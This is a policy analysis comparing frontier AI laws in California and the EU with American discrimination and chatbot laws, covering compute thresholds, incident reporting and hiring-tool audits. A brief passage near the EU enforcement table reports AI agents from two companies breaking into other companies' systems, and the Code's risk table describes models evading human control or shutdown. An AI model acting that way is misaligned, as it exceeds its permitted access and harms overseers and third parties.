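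The threshold may come to cover far more models than lawmakers had in mind. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast between 45 and 148 by the end of 2028. CSIS counted three in May 2026, well behind the projected pace, either because growth has been slower or because developers reveal too little for outsiders to count accurately. The counts are shaky even for well-known models such as GPT-4.5, which Epoch AI's 2025 list put below the threshold, at 6.4 × 10^25, and CSIS put above it.

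One alternative is a compute threshold that rises with the largest training run. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* estimated that a threshold set at a tenth of the largest run's compute would cover a steady 14 to 16 models. That would keep the law focused on the frontier. But a model that can design pathogens doesn't become safer because a competitor has trained a bigger one, and its developer's duties would eventually lapse as the threshold rose. Maldonado prefers a definition based on dangerous abilities, which federal experts would set and regularly update. This deals with that problem but depends on the tests that Bommasani and colleagues thought were not ready.

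### The industry case against SB 1047

Companies had more to fear from SB 1047's duties than from its definition of a large model. Gluck (2024), in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*, reported that many in Silicon Valley, including OpenAI, staunchly opposed the bill. According to Singer and Phillips-Robins, critics objected to new liability for harm, a requirement that developers be able to shut models down, and a rule that cloud computing companies verify their customers' identities.

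Under SB 1047, a court would decide afterwards whether a developer had taken "reasonable care" to prevent critical harm. For a model that cost $100 million in computing, the maximum penalty was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one, plus damages. The bill as passed allowed penalties if a violation caused a single death or injury, damaged property or created an imminent threat to public safety. Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* described a narrower rule, in which fines applied only where a violation led to critical harm.

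Technology companies and investors also made a more basic objection, that the risks were too speculative to legislate on at all. NetChoice, for example, called the harms "entirely theoretical." Redrafting the bill could address Newsom's argument about size but not this objection, which applies to any trigger.

Newsom wrote that he disagreed with people "who say there's no problem here to solve", but he also insisted that any law rest on "empirical evidence and science". His experts then argued that evidence includes modeling and scientific reasoning as well as past harm, since people can predict that a nuclear weapon would do extensive damage without watching one explode. The comparison makes AI forecasting seem more reliable than it is. Physicists have a well-tested theory of nuclear explosions, whereas the experts themselves reported that some specialists thought catastrophic AI risks were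 decades away and others thought they might be months away. Such wide disagreement is a reason to be cautious about imposing expensive duties, but it doesn't justify doing nothing.

### What Newsom vetoed and what he signed

Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) a year to the day after he vetoed the earlier bill.

| | SB 1047, vetoed | SB 53, signed |
|---|---|---|
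| Training compute | More than 10^26 operations (less for some fine-tuned models) | More than 10^26 operations |
| Money test | Training cost above $100 million | Revenue above $500 million, for the main duties |
| Kind of model | Any AI model | General-purpose models only |
| Does use matter? | No | No |
| Who can change the computing figure | A state agency, from 2027 | The legislature, after yearly advice |
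| Safeguards | Reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Whatever the developer's published framework promises |
| Release of a dangerous model | Banned if the risk is unreasonable | No ban |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut the model down | No such duty |
| Cloud companies | Must check large customers | No duties |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30%, plus damages | $1 million per violation |

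Hardly anything in the top half of the table addresses the objections in Newsom's veto message. SB 53 kept SB 1047's computing threshold and still doesn't take into account how people use a model. It does less than SB 1047 about small, specialized models, because it excludes models built only for biology, whatever their size. Newsom also asked for a law that could keep pace with the technology, but SB 53 lacks the provision in SB 1047 that would have let an agency change the threshold.

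The new revenue test takes the law further from Newsom's position. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained that the test was meant to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups. That is a reasonable aim, but it lets a small company with a dangerous frontier model escape the main duties. Bommasani and colleagues had warned against general tests of a developer's size for this reason, using DeepSeek as their example. The legislature acknowledged the gap in its findings, where it wrote that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier might pose catastrophic risks in future and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". SB 1047's supporters had given Newsom the same answer a year earlier.

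The two bills differ in the bottom half of the table. The shutdown duty, for example, shrank in stages. A July 2025 draft of SB 53 required developers only to disclose whether they could shut a model down, and the final law doesn't require even that. After the veto, Wiener complained that AI companies "face no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers", Legal Dive reported. SB 53 does impose binding requirements, but mainly that companies publish their plans and follow them.

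In *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message*, Newsom (2025) credited the expert report with giving the state a roadmap and did not repeat his earlier complaints about size and use. The report met one demand from his veto message, for a better base of evidence, and the evidence of risk had grown since then. This helps explain why he was willing to sign a law about catastrophe, but not why he accepted a size trigger, since his own experts had advised against relying on training compute alone. The most likely explanation is that he cared more about the burden on companies than about the trigger, although he never said so.

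The California Department of Technology must review the definitions in the state's frontier AI law each year, including the trigger, and the first review is due by 1 January 2027. The department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page invited public comments for the review until June 2026. Training compute does better than any measure of danger on two of the review's criteria, simplicity and early notice to companies. None of the criteria concerns how people use a model.

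## The European Union's broader definition of harm

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act covers both mass-casualty weapons and biased hiring software. It came into force in August 2024, though its parts take effect at different times. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation that amended the Act in July 2026, lists the protection of "health, safety and fundamental rights" among its aims. Fundamental rights are those in the EU's Charter, such as privacy and freedom from discrimination.

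The EU AI Act, which people often have in mind when they argue that one law can deal with both everyday and severe harms, has separate rules for the two. The first set applies to risky uses of AI, and the second to the developers of the most capable general-purpose models.

### Hiring, credit and other high-risk uses

Under the Act, an AI system is high-risk if its maker intends it for certain purposes in any of eight areas. These include employment, education, critical infrastructure, law enforcement and access to essential services, according to *High-risk AI systems*, a guide by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. AI systems used as safety components in products such as toys and medical devices can also be high-risk. The rules apply regardless of how much computing went into training, so they cover a small program for ranking job applicants, which the American frontier laws leave out.

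Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. The provider must meet requirements on data quality, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and security. The system must also go through a conformity assessment, which checks it against those requirements, before it goes on sale, according to AFME's *Targeted stakeholder consultation on classification of AI systems as high-risk*, a paper by a European financial industry group. Deployers, the organizations that use the system, have duties too. According to the commentary *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, banks that use AI to judge creditworthiness and insurers that use it to set prices must first assess how the system might affect people's fundamental rights.

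The European Commission's *Employment* guidance gives examples of hiring software that is high-risk and hiring software that is not. A tool that scores CVs and shows recruiters the top five candidates is high-risk, even if the recruiters can override it, because they rely heavily on its ranking. A system that chooses which social media users see a job advertisement is also high-risk. A tool that only schedules interviews is exempt because it performs a narrow procedural task. The rules do not cover a tool that helps applicants improve their own CVs.

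Providers of high-risk systems must also look for bias and correct it. A company can't check whether its tool marks down disabled applicants unless it knows which applicants are disabled, but European privacy law restricts the use of such data. The Act therefore lets these providers use sensitive data to detect bias, under strict safeguards. The 2026 amendment extends this permission to deployers and to providers of other AI systems.

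### What makes a risk systemic

The rules for the most capable models concern "systemic risk". Rearranged as a formula, the definition in the European Commission's *Article 3* looks like this:

```
a risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models
AND with a significant impact on the EU market, because of
    ( the models' reach
      OR actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety,
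         public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole )
AND able to spread at scale across the value chain
```

The value chain is the series of businesses between a model's developer and the people who use it. A flaw in a model can spread along the chain when thousands of companies build products on that model.

To count as one of the most advanced, a model must have capabilities that "match or exceed" those of the leading models. The Act presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. As Maldonado notes, a developer can rebut this presumption by showing that its model is less capable than the leading ones. By CSIS's May 2026 count, the EU threshold covers roughly eighteen models, compared with three under the American one.

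The definition sets no minimum number of victims or amount of financial damage, but the words "specific to" exclude many harms. As with California's marginal risk test, a developer could argue that biased hiring doesn't qualify because it predates frontier models. The counterargument is that a single frontier model could spread the same bias to thousands of employers at once, through many different products.

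Article 55 of the Act, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, gives developers of these models four duties:

- test the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave
- assess and mitigate systemic risks from its development, release or use
- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models
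- protect the model and its hardware against cyberattacks.

The AI Act's duty to mitigate goes further than SB 53, which mainly holds developers to safeguards they have chosen themselves. But even with its broader definition of harm, the Act places lighter duties on developers than SB 1047 would have. Experts told CSIS that even staunch European supporters of AI safety would have found SB 1047 too burdensome, and EU negotiators never considered compulsory shutdown powers or duties for companies that supply computing power.

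### Four named risks and a longer list

Article 55 doesn't specify what makes an assessment adequate. For details, developers can follow the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that independent experts drafted at the Commission's request. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI are among the companies that signed its safety and security chapter, according to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A developer that doesn't sign must show the Commission that it complies in some other adequate way.

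The full text is in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Signatories must always assess four "specified" risks, three of which resemble the pathways in the state laws.

| Risk named in the Code | What it covers | Closest condition in the state laws |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Enabling chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents | Expert-level help with the same kinds of weapon |
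| Loss of control | People losing the ability to direct, change or shut down a model reliably | A model evading its developer's or user's control |
| Cyber offence | Enabling large, sophisticated attacks, including by making them easier for people to carry out | Cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight |
| Harmful manipulation | Distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers | None |

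Even this core is broader than the American definition. It includes large cyberattacks that people direct step by step, which SB 53's autonomy pathway leaves out.

Discrimination and other societal harms go through a longer process. The developer first lists risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code gives examples to consider, including discrimination, loss of privacy, damage to public mental health and threats to democracy. The developer then uses the tests in the legal definition to decide which of the listed risks are systemic, and fully assesses only those. A developer can therefore consider discrimination, conclude that the risk isn't specific to advanced models, and not assess it further.

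If the developer classifies discrimination as a systemic risk, it has to gather information, test the model and estimate how likely and severe the harm is. It then decides whether the risk is acceptable. For the four named risks, the developer must base that decision on measurable levels of capability, including at least one the model hasn't reached. For other systemic risks, it may use different criteria if such levels aren't suitable.

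This difference makes sense. A laboratory can measure whether a model helps beginners complete the steps of making a pathogen, and set a level that triggers stronger safeguards. Bias is a tendency that varies with the task and the people affected, so it is hard to place on a scale of capability. But looser criteria also make it easier for a developer to declare a risk acceptable. This matters because a signatory may not release a model while any of its systemic risks is unacceptable. SB 53 has no such restriction.

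CSIS is right that the Code covers risks to fundamental rights as well as the four named categories, so Maldonado slightly overstates in writing that the Code narrows systemic risk to those four. But how much this broader coverage protects people depends largely on developers' own judgments.

In a statement published with the chapter, the experts who led the drafting urged the Commission to make clear that the duties apply only to risks specific to the frontier of AI capabilities. If the Commission enforces the systemic-risk rules that way, they probably won't cover most ordinary discrimination.

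### Reporting a single death

The Act is much broader about harm that has already happened. It defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to any of the following:

- the death of a person or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights
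- serious harm to property or the environment.

Harm to one person is enough to meet the European Union's definition, and the harm doesn't have to be specific to advanced models. The Code sets deadlines for the developer's first report to the AI Office.

| What the model's involvement led to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
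| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to mental or physical health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

The reporting period starts when the developer learns or reasonably suspects that its model was involved in an incident. The developer must then update the AI Office at least every four weeks until it has dealt with the incident, and send a final report within 60 days after that. Serious cybersecurity breaches come from the Code, although CSIS lists them as part of the Act's own definition.

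The item on fundamental rights is surprisingly broad. Harm to health or property has to be "serious", but the definition doesn't apply that word to breaches of rights. Read literally, it would cover a single unlawful job rejection. If a model had 100 million users in Europe and contributed to one such breach per million users each year, its developer would have to file 100 reports a year. The Code eases the burden a little by letting developers combine similar incidents and give less detail about minor ones.

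Providers of high-risk systems have a separate reporting duty under Article 73, which the European Commission (2025) explained in draft guidance. Their deadlines are similar, generally 15 days but 10 for a possible death and 2 for the most urgent cases. The law firm Latham & Watkins' summary, *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*, describes an exception for sectors that already have equivalent reporting rules, where providers would report only violations of fundamental rights under Article 73.

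### Four events under both systems

The table assumes that each event involves a frontier model whose developer is subject to the state laws and has signed the Code.

| Event | Does it meet the state laws' harm threshold? | Developer's report under the EU Code | EU high-risk rules, once they apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot's advice contributes to one person's death | No | Within 10 days | Probably don't cover it |
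| A hiring tool discriminates against women | No | Within 15 days | Require bias checks before sale and incident reports afterwards |
| An outage of critical infrastructure does $300 million of damage | No, unless more than 50 people also die or suffer serious injuries | Within 2 days if the disruption is irreversible, otherwise probably 5 or 15 | Cover it if the AI was a safety component of the infrastructure |
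| A chemical attack seriously injures 60 people | Yes, if the model gave expert-level help | Within 15 days, or 10 if anyone dies | Don't cover it |

The European rules do more about the death than the state laws do, but mostly after it happens, when the developer must report it. The developer had to take precautions against such deaths only if it had classified harm to users' mental health as a systemic risk. The state laws also sometimes require a report after a single death, for example if the developer lost control of the model.

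In the hiring case, the developer of the underlying model may never find out what happened, because it may not see the employer's rankings or hear from rejected applicants, who usually see only a rejection. To reduce this problem, the Code has developers watch news reports and incident databases and tell customers and users how to report harm. If the tool runs on a small model, the Code doesn't apply, and only the high-risk rules can cover it.

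Suppose a power grid fails for three days and then works normally again. The disruption is serious but arguably not irreversible, so the two-day deadline might not apply. The developer would then have five days if a cyberattack caused the outage, or fifteen if something else did and the loss counts as serious harm to property. A $300 million loss from the outage would be less than a third of the money threshold in the state laws.

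Only the chemical attack clearly counts under both systems. If it had injured 30 people instead of 60, it would have fallen below the American threshold, but the European duties would have been the same. European deadlines can be longer, though. A developer would have 15 days to report the 60 injuries to the AI Office, compared with 72 hours under New York's law.

### The case for putting both in one law

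A broad law doesn't depend on a companion bill passing. California put its rules on automated decisions and frontier AI in separate bills, and only the frontier AI bill, SB 53, passed. European lawmakers adopted both sets of rules in the same Act.

The arrangement also brings related information together in one office. Under the 2026 amendment, the AI Office generally supervises both a general-purpose model and the AI systems that the same corporate group builds on it, so officials who read a company's assessment of its model can also investigate how its chatbot treats people. A frontier AI office in New York, by contrast, has no general responsibility for biased hiring software.

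European lawmakers can also extend the law to new harms without creating a new regulator. In 2026 they banned AI systems made to produce child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers systems that foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material because their providers failed to install adequate safeguards. But adding a harm to a broad law can take as much careful drafting as writing a separate law. The European Parliament and Council needed several pages to explain what counts as realistic, intimate and adequate.

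The Act is weaker evidence that one *definition* can cover everything. Although it is a single statute, it roughly follows the separate layers of law that Maldonado recommends. Its hiring rules depend on a system's intended use, and its systemic-risk rules depend on a model's capabilities. American legislators could copy that structure with two bills, provided both passed.

### Vagueness and cost

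Companies can reasonably complain that the terms "significant impact" and "society as a whole" are unclear. For example, careful lawyers could disagree about whether a chatbot that makes some of its users lonelier poses a systemic risk. One might say it does because of the number of users and the effect on public health. Another might say that simpler chatbots have the same effect, so the risk isn't specific to advanced models. Under the Code, developers are supposed to interpret its list of risks in good faith, but people doing so could still disagree about a case like this.

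After a disaster, a threshold of 50 people is usually much clearer than the European wording, which leaves more room for argument about which kinds of harm count. The difference is smaller before release, because a developer in California still has to estimate how many people a model might help someone injure, and SB 53 leaves several of its key terms undefined.

Uncertainty is also riskier for developers in Europe because the penalties are larger. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its yearly sales (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). For a company with $10 billion in sales, that is up to $300 million, or 300 times California's maximum for a single violation.

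Maldonado calls over-inclusion "a compliance tax", because developers have to pay for risk frameworks and reports on models that pose no catastrophic risk. The Code's lead drafters had a similar worry. They wrote the safety chapter assuming that only 5 to 15 companies would have systemic-risk duties, but warned that hundreds of models might pass 10^25 operations within a few years. They asked the Commission to update the threshold and give developers a quick, reliable way to contest the presumption.

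This is a good argument for raising the compute threshold, but it doesn't show that the definition of harm is too broad. The EU could raise the threshold to 10^26 FLOP and still require developers of models above it to report deaths and breaches of rights.

A broad law needs more officials to enforce it. The drafting leaders supported a proposal to expand the Commission's AI safety unit to 100 staff and the whole team implementing the AI Act to 200. They also wanted higher pay and faster hiring, since the Commission competes with AI companies for specialists.

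### Hiring rules postponed until December 2027

The systemic-risk rules took effect on schedule. The high-risk rules, which contain most of the Act's protection against biased software, did not.

| Rules | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' duties on systemic risk | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
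| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information from developers, examine their models and order recalls, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission's first formal investigations may concern AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic that broke into other companies' systems. Stanciuc reported on 6 December 2026 that the Commission was assessing the two companies' replies to its questions. But lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these events, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

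The European Parliament and Council blamed the delay for high-risk systems on late technical standards and on member states that were slow to set up the necessary authorities, which they said had made compliance a burden "heavier than expected". The law's breadth is probably part of the cause, because a law that covers hiring, credit and medical devices needs detailed standards for very different products. But the kind of duty matters too. SB 53 needs no such standards because it lets each developer write its own safety framework, and a discrimination law that relied on disclosure might not need them either.

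The delay weakens the practical case for the European design. The EU avoided the outright failure that Alex Bores feared for broad AI bills, but its rules for everyday harms still fell behind its rules for advanced models. If a biased tool rejects a woman in December 2026, Europe's equality and privacy laws still protect her, but the Act doesn't yet require the tool's maker to have checked it for bias.

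If a company lawfully puts a hiring system on the market before 2 December 2027, the high-risk rules generally won't apply to it unless the company later makes significant changes to the system's design. The company can keep selling new copies of the same system after that date.

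## Whether discrimination and consumer laws cover what is left out

Scott Wiener and Alex Bores left discrimination and everyday consumer harms to other laws, several of which existed by December 2026. But Colorado's law and one set of California rules don't take effect until 1 January 2027, and New York City has barely enforced its hiring law, which has applied since 2023.

### What a discrimination law requires

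Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2024, was the most complete American attempt. It had no compute threshold and applied to any AI system that was a substantial factor in a "consequential decision" about someone's education, job, loan, housing, insurance, health care, or legal or government services.

Suppose a Denver bank bought software to score loan applicants. The software company, as developer, would have had to tell the bank what kinds of data it had trained the system on and how it had tested for discrimination. The bank, as deployer, would have had to run a risk-management program and complete an impact assessment every year, checking whether the scores disadvantaged protected groups. It would also have had to tell applicants about the software. If it refused someone a loan, it would have had to give that person the reasons, a chance to correct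 wrong data and, where feasible, an appeal to a human.

Both companies also had to use "reasonable care" to protect people from algorithmic discrimination and tell the state attorney general if they found any. The act set no minimum number of victims or amount of damage.

The impact assessment mattered because it could find patterns that no applicant can see. A woman whose application is refused knows only about her own case. Notice and appeal help her if the software used the wrong income figure, but she won't learn from them that it refuses women more often than men with the same finances.

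### Colorado's retreat

The 2024 act never took effect. Lawmakers postponed it from February to 30 June 2026 (Lowenstein Sandler, *Colorado’s AI Landscape*). On 27 April, a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). Four days later, senators introduced a replacement, SB 26-189. It passed the Senate 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6, and Polis signed it on 14 May (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026).

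| | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Duty of care against discrimination | Developers and deployers | None, but older discrimination laws still apply |
| Impact assessment | Every year | None |
| Reports of discrimination to the attorney general | Within 90 days | None |
| Notice that software is in use | Yes | Yes, though a prominent public notice is enough |
| Explanation after a refusal | Yes | Within 30 days |
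| Human review | Where technically feasible | Where "commercially reasonable" |
| Developer's documents | Include how it tested for discrimination | Intended uses, kinds of training data, known limits, instructions |
| Who enforces it | Attorney general | Attorney general, usually after a 60-day chance to fix the problem, until 2030 |

Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the repeal and replacement to growing concern about overregulation. Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* describes the remaining duties as transparency, notice, recordkeeping and human review. A company can meet all of these without checking whether its software discriminates.

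Some of the new duties are well designed. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* requires a human reviewer to have training and the authority to change the decision, and to look at the underlying evidence rather than simply defer to the software. The act also voids contract terms that make one company pay for another's discrimination. Without that rule, a vendor could sell a biased tool and leave the employer to pay all the damages. Holland & Knight (2026) tell businesses to look for such terms in their contracts with AI suppliers.

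The act has large exemptions, however. Its main duties do not apply to most decisions by health-care providers and health insurers covered by federal privacy law, unless the decisions concern employment. Insurers that comply with an older Colorado law on algorithms also count as complying with this one. Most of the act might therefore not apply to a hospital program like the one that gave Black patients lower scores.

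The state also doesn't plan to spend much on enforcement. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would need 0.4 of a full-time employee. In October 2026 the department said it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objected in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that this promise wouldn't bind the department, and asked for a delay of at least twelve months. EPIC, a privacy group, and two consumer organizations asked for stronger rules.

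A pending lawsuit by xAI could delay the law's start, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

### Illinois and California

Two of the three states with catastrophe laws also have statewide rules on AI in hiring. In Illinois, amendments to the Human Rights Act took effect in January 2026. An employer violates them if its use of AI has the effect of discriminating, even unintentionally, or if it uses zip codes as a stand-in for race or another protected trait. It must also tell workers and applicants when it uses AI in decisions about hiring, promotion or dismissal. A person can complain to the state's Department of Human Rights and later go to court. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) places the amendments within a growing body of state and local oversight.

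Unlike Colorado's new act, the Illinois amendments directly cover discriminatory outcomes. But they don't require employers to test the software they use, and their duties apply to employers, not to the companies that make the software.

Employment regulations from California's Civil Rights Council, in effect since October 2025, confirm that the state's discrimination law applies to automated decisions. Employers must keep the relevant records for four years, and a court can consider whether an employer tested for bias and what it did about the results. This gives employers a reason to test, though the regulations don't require it. The regulations can also apply to a vendor that acts as an employer's agent.

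The other set comes from the state's privacy agency and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Businesses that use ADMT for important decisions will have to tell people beforehand, explain the result on request and, in many cases, let them opt out or appeal to a human. They will also have to assess the risks to people's privacy. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) points out that many systems fall outside these rules because the underlying privacy law covers only certain businesses. Most small companies, nonprofits and government agencies are exempt.

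Colorado's and California's definitions of ADMT also differ. Suppose software ranks 200 applicants, and a trained recruiter reads every file and sometimes overrules the ranking. California's privacy rules probably don't apply, because they cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human judgment. Colorado's act probably applies, because it covers a ranking that affects the outcome and is more than a trivial factor in it. An employer could avoid California's rules by giving its recruiters more time to read, which might be good for applicants. It could also claim that recruiters read the files when they only click "approve", and an applicant would struggle to prove otherwise.

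### What happened in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, has by far the most evidence on how it works in practice. An employer that uses an automated hiring or promotion tool must have an independent auditor check it every year for differences in results by race and sex. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates that it uses the tool. Fines run up to $1,500 per violation per day.

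The main statistic is the impact ratio, which compares each group's success rate with that of the most successful group. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, give an example in which 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women get through:

```
impact ratio for women = (40/100) ÷ (50/100) = 0.8
```

Federal agencies have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, though not as proof of illegal discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without violating that law.

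Few employers publish audits or notices to candidates. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 and notices from 13. Gerchick and colleagues then searched for more than a year and found 116 audits, in 44 reports, published up to early November 2024. They found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although an industry report had found that more than 98% of those companies use software to manage applications.

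An outsider can't tell from these numbers whether an employer is exempt or ignoring the law, because employers judge for themselves whether the law covers their tools. Under the city's rules, a tool counts only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule a human. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) calls employers' discretion over this test "unfettered", and PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring* lists it among the reasons for the low numbers.

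The published audits have problems of their own. About 53% contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8. Some of those low ratios may be chance, because an audit compares many groups and some have few members. On the other hand, 83% of the audits lacked race or sex data for some applicants, and the missing people could change the results a great deal. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much by supposing that everyone with missing data belonged to one group:

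```
lowest possible rate  = selected ÷ (applicants + missing)
highest possible rate = (selected + missing) ÷ (applicants + missing)
```

The 100 women above, 40 of whom got through, might have applied alongside 100 people of unknown sex. If those 100 were all women and none got through, the women's rate would fall to 40/200, or 0.2. If they were all women and all got through, it would rise to 140/200, or 0.7. With the men's rate at 0.5, the impact ratio could be anything from 0.4 to 1.4. Under this extreme assumption, 70% of the ratios that Gerchick and colleagues examined could have been below 0.8. The figure was 28% when they assumed that applicants of unknown sex resembled the others.

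Auditors may also combine data from several employers, so an audit on a company's website may contain little or no data from that company. Some auditors used invented test data, in one case with scores from a random number generator, which can't show how a tool treats real applicants.

The New York State Comptroller audited New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City officials had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems. They also made test calls to the city's complaint line, and 75% of the calls never reached the right department. The city has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

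Nobody has shown whether Local Law 144 made hiring more or less fair, because these studies measured paperwork and enforcement. They do show two weaknesses that legislators elsewhere could avoid. The law lets employers decide privately that they are exempt, and its enforcement relies on complaints from people who don't know that software rejected them. Colorado's act has a broader definition and requires an individual explanation after a refusal, so it should do better on both counts, although its enforcement budget is less reassuring.

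### What older laws already reach

Discrimination by software was illegal before any of the frontier AI laws passed. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers race and sex in employment, and later federal laws cover age and disability. None of these civil rights laws sets a minimum number of victims. In a disparate-impact case, a worker points to a practice that hurts a protected group, such as a screening test, and the employer then has to justify it.

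Protection varies by field. Federal law requires a lender that refuses credit to give its main reasons, even if a computer made the decision, but a rejected job applicant generally has no federal right to an explanation. Federal enforcement also weakened in April 2025, when President Donald Trump told agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. That leaves more of the enforcement to private lawsuits and the states.

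The most important of those lawsuits is *Mobley v. Workday*. Workday sells software that thousands of employers use to handle job applications. According to HR Dive (2026), Derek Mobley alleges that employers using Workday's screening tools rejected him for more than 100 jobs. He sued Workday in 2023 instead of the employers, so the case tests whether old law applies to a company that builds hiring tools.

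So far, Judge Rita Lin has mostly said yes. She rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency but accepted that it could be an agent of the employers, because they had plausibly given it the job of rejecting and advancing candidates. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) summarizes her reasoning. In May 2025 she let the age claim proceed as a nationwide group action, though Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) notes that the standard at that stage was low. In March 2026 she ruled that federal age-discrimination law lets job applicants, not only employees, bring disparate-impact claims.

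Lin ruled again in June, allowing a claim that the software picks up signs of illness or disability, such as gaps in employment, and holding that California law can apply to applicants and jobs outside the state, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). Workday calls the claims false and says its tools consider only job qualifications.

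More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 10 November 2026, Workday asked Lin to break up that group and to refuse to certify other groups that might include millions of applicants, as Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports from the court filings. The company argues that for most of the 15,000 there is no evidence that its AI features scored them. It adds that employers switch on and configure those features separately, and that recruiters make the decisions. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

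Workday argues that applicants in the lawsuit report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. This argument is weaker than it looks, since people join a lawsuit like this because employers rejected them. To find out whether the features raised the rejection rate, someone would have to compare all applicants, including those who got jobs.

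The age claim has a more serious problem. According to Workday, the data the plaintiffs obtained contains no ages, so their expert did not analyze age. More than three years after the case began, neither side has publicly shown how the tools treat people over 40. If Judge Lin breaks up the group, most of its members probably won't sue alone over one lost job.

The case is one of few lawsuits over AI hiring tools, though surveys cited by Claims Journal found that more than 80% of American employers use them. Experts say this is because such cases are complex and many applicants don't know an employer used AI. Colorado's act gives nobody a new right to sue, but its notices could help, because a person who knows about the software can bring a claim under an older law.

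### Chatbots and consumer protection

Discrimination laws don't help someone whom a chatbot encourages to harm himself. California dealt with part of that problem in Senate Bill 243, which Newsom signed two weeks after SB 53. The law took effect in January 2026 and covers "companion chatbots", AI systems that can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over many conversations. Customer-service bots and some other products are exempt.

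An operator must make clear that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person could be misled. It may not run the chatbot without a procedure for preventing content about suicide, which must include referring users at risk to a crisis service. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must take steps to prevent sexually explicit images and, at least every three hours, remind the child to take a break and that the chatbot is not human.

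Someone injured by a violation can sue for $1,000 per violation or actual damages, whichever is greater, so harm to one child is enough for a lawsuit. The law also avoids much of the problem that arises in hiring, because the company that runs a popular chatbot often built the model too and can see the conversations.

It is too early to say how well SB 243 works. Operators don't have to begin their annual reports on crisis referrals until July 2027, and the extra protections for minors depend on the company knowing a user's age. The law's scope is also uncertain. A lawsuit against Google over a 13-year-old's use of Gemini includes a claim under the law, and Bot Mutiny notes that the claim may depend on one of the exclusions. The case relies largely on a school's records of the girl's searches because, the complaint alleges, Google is withholding the rest of the conversation.

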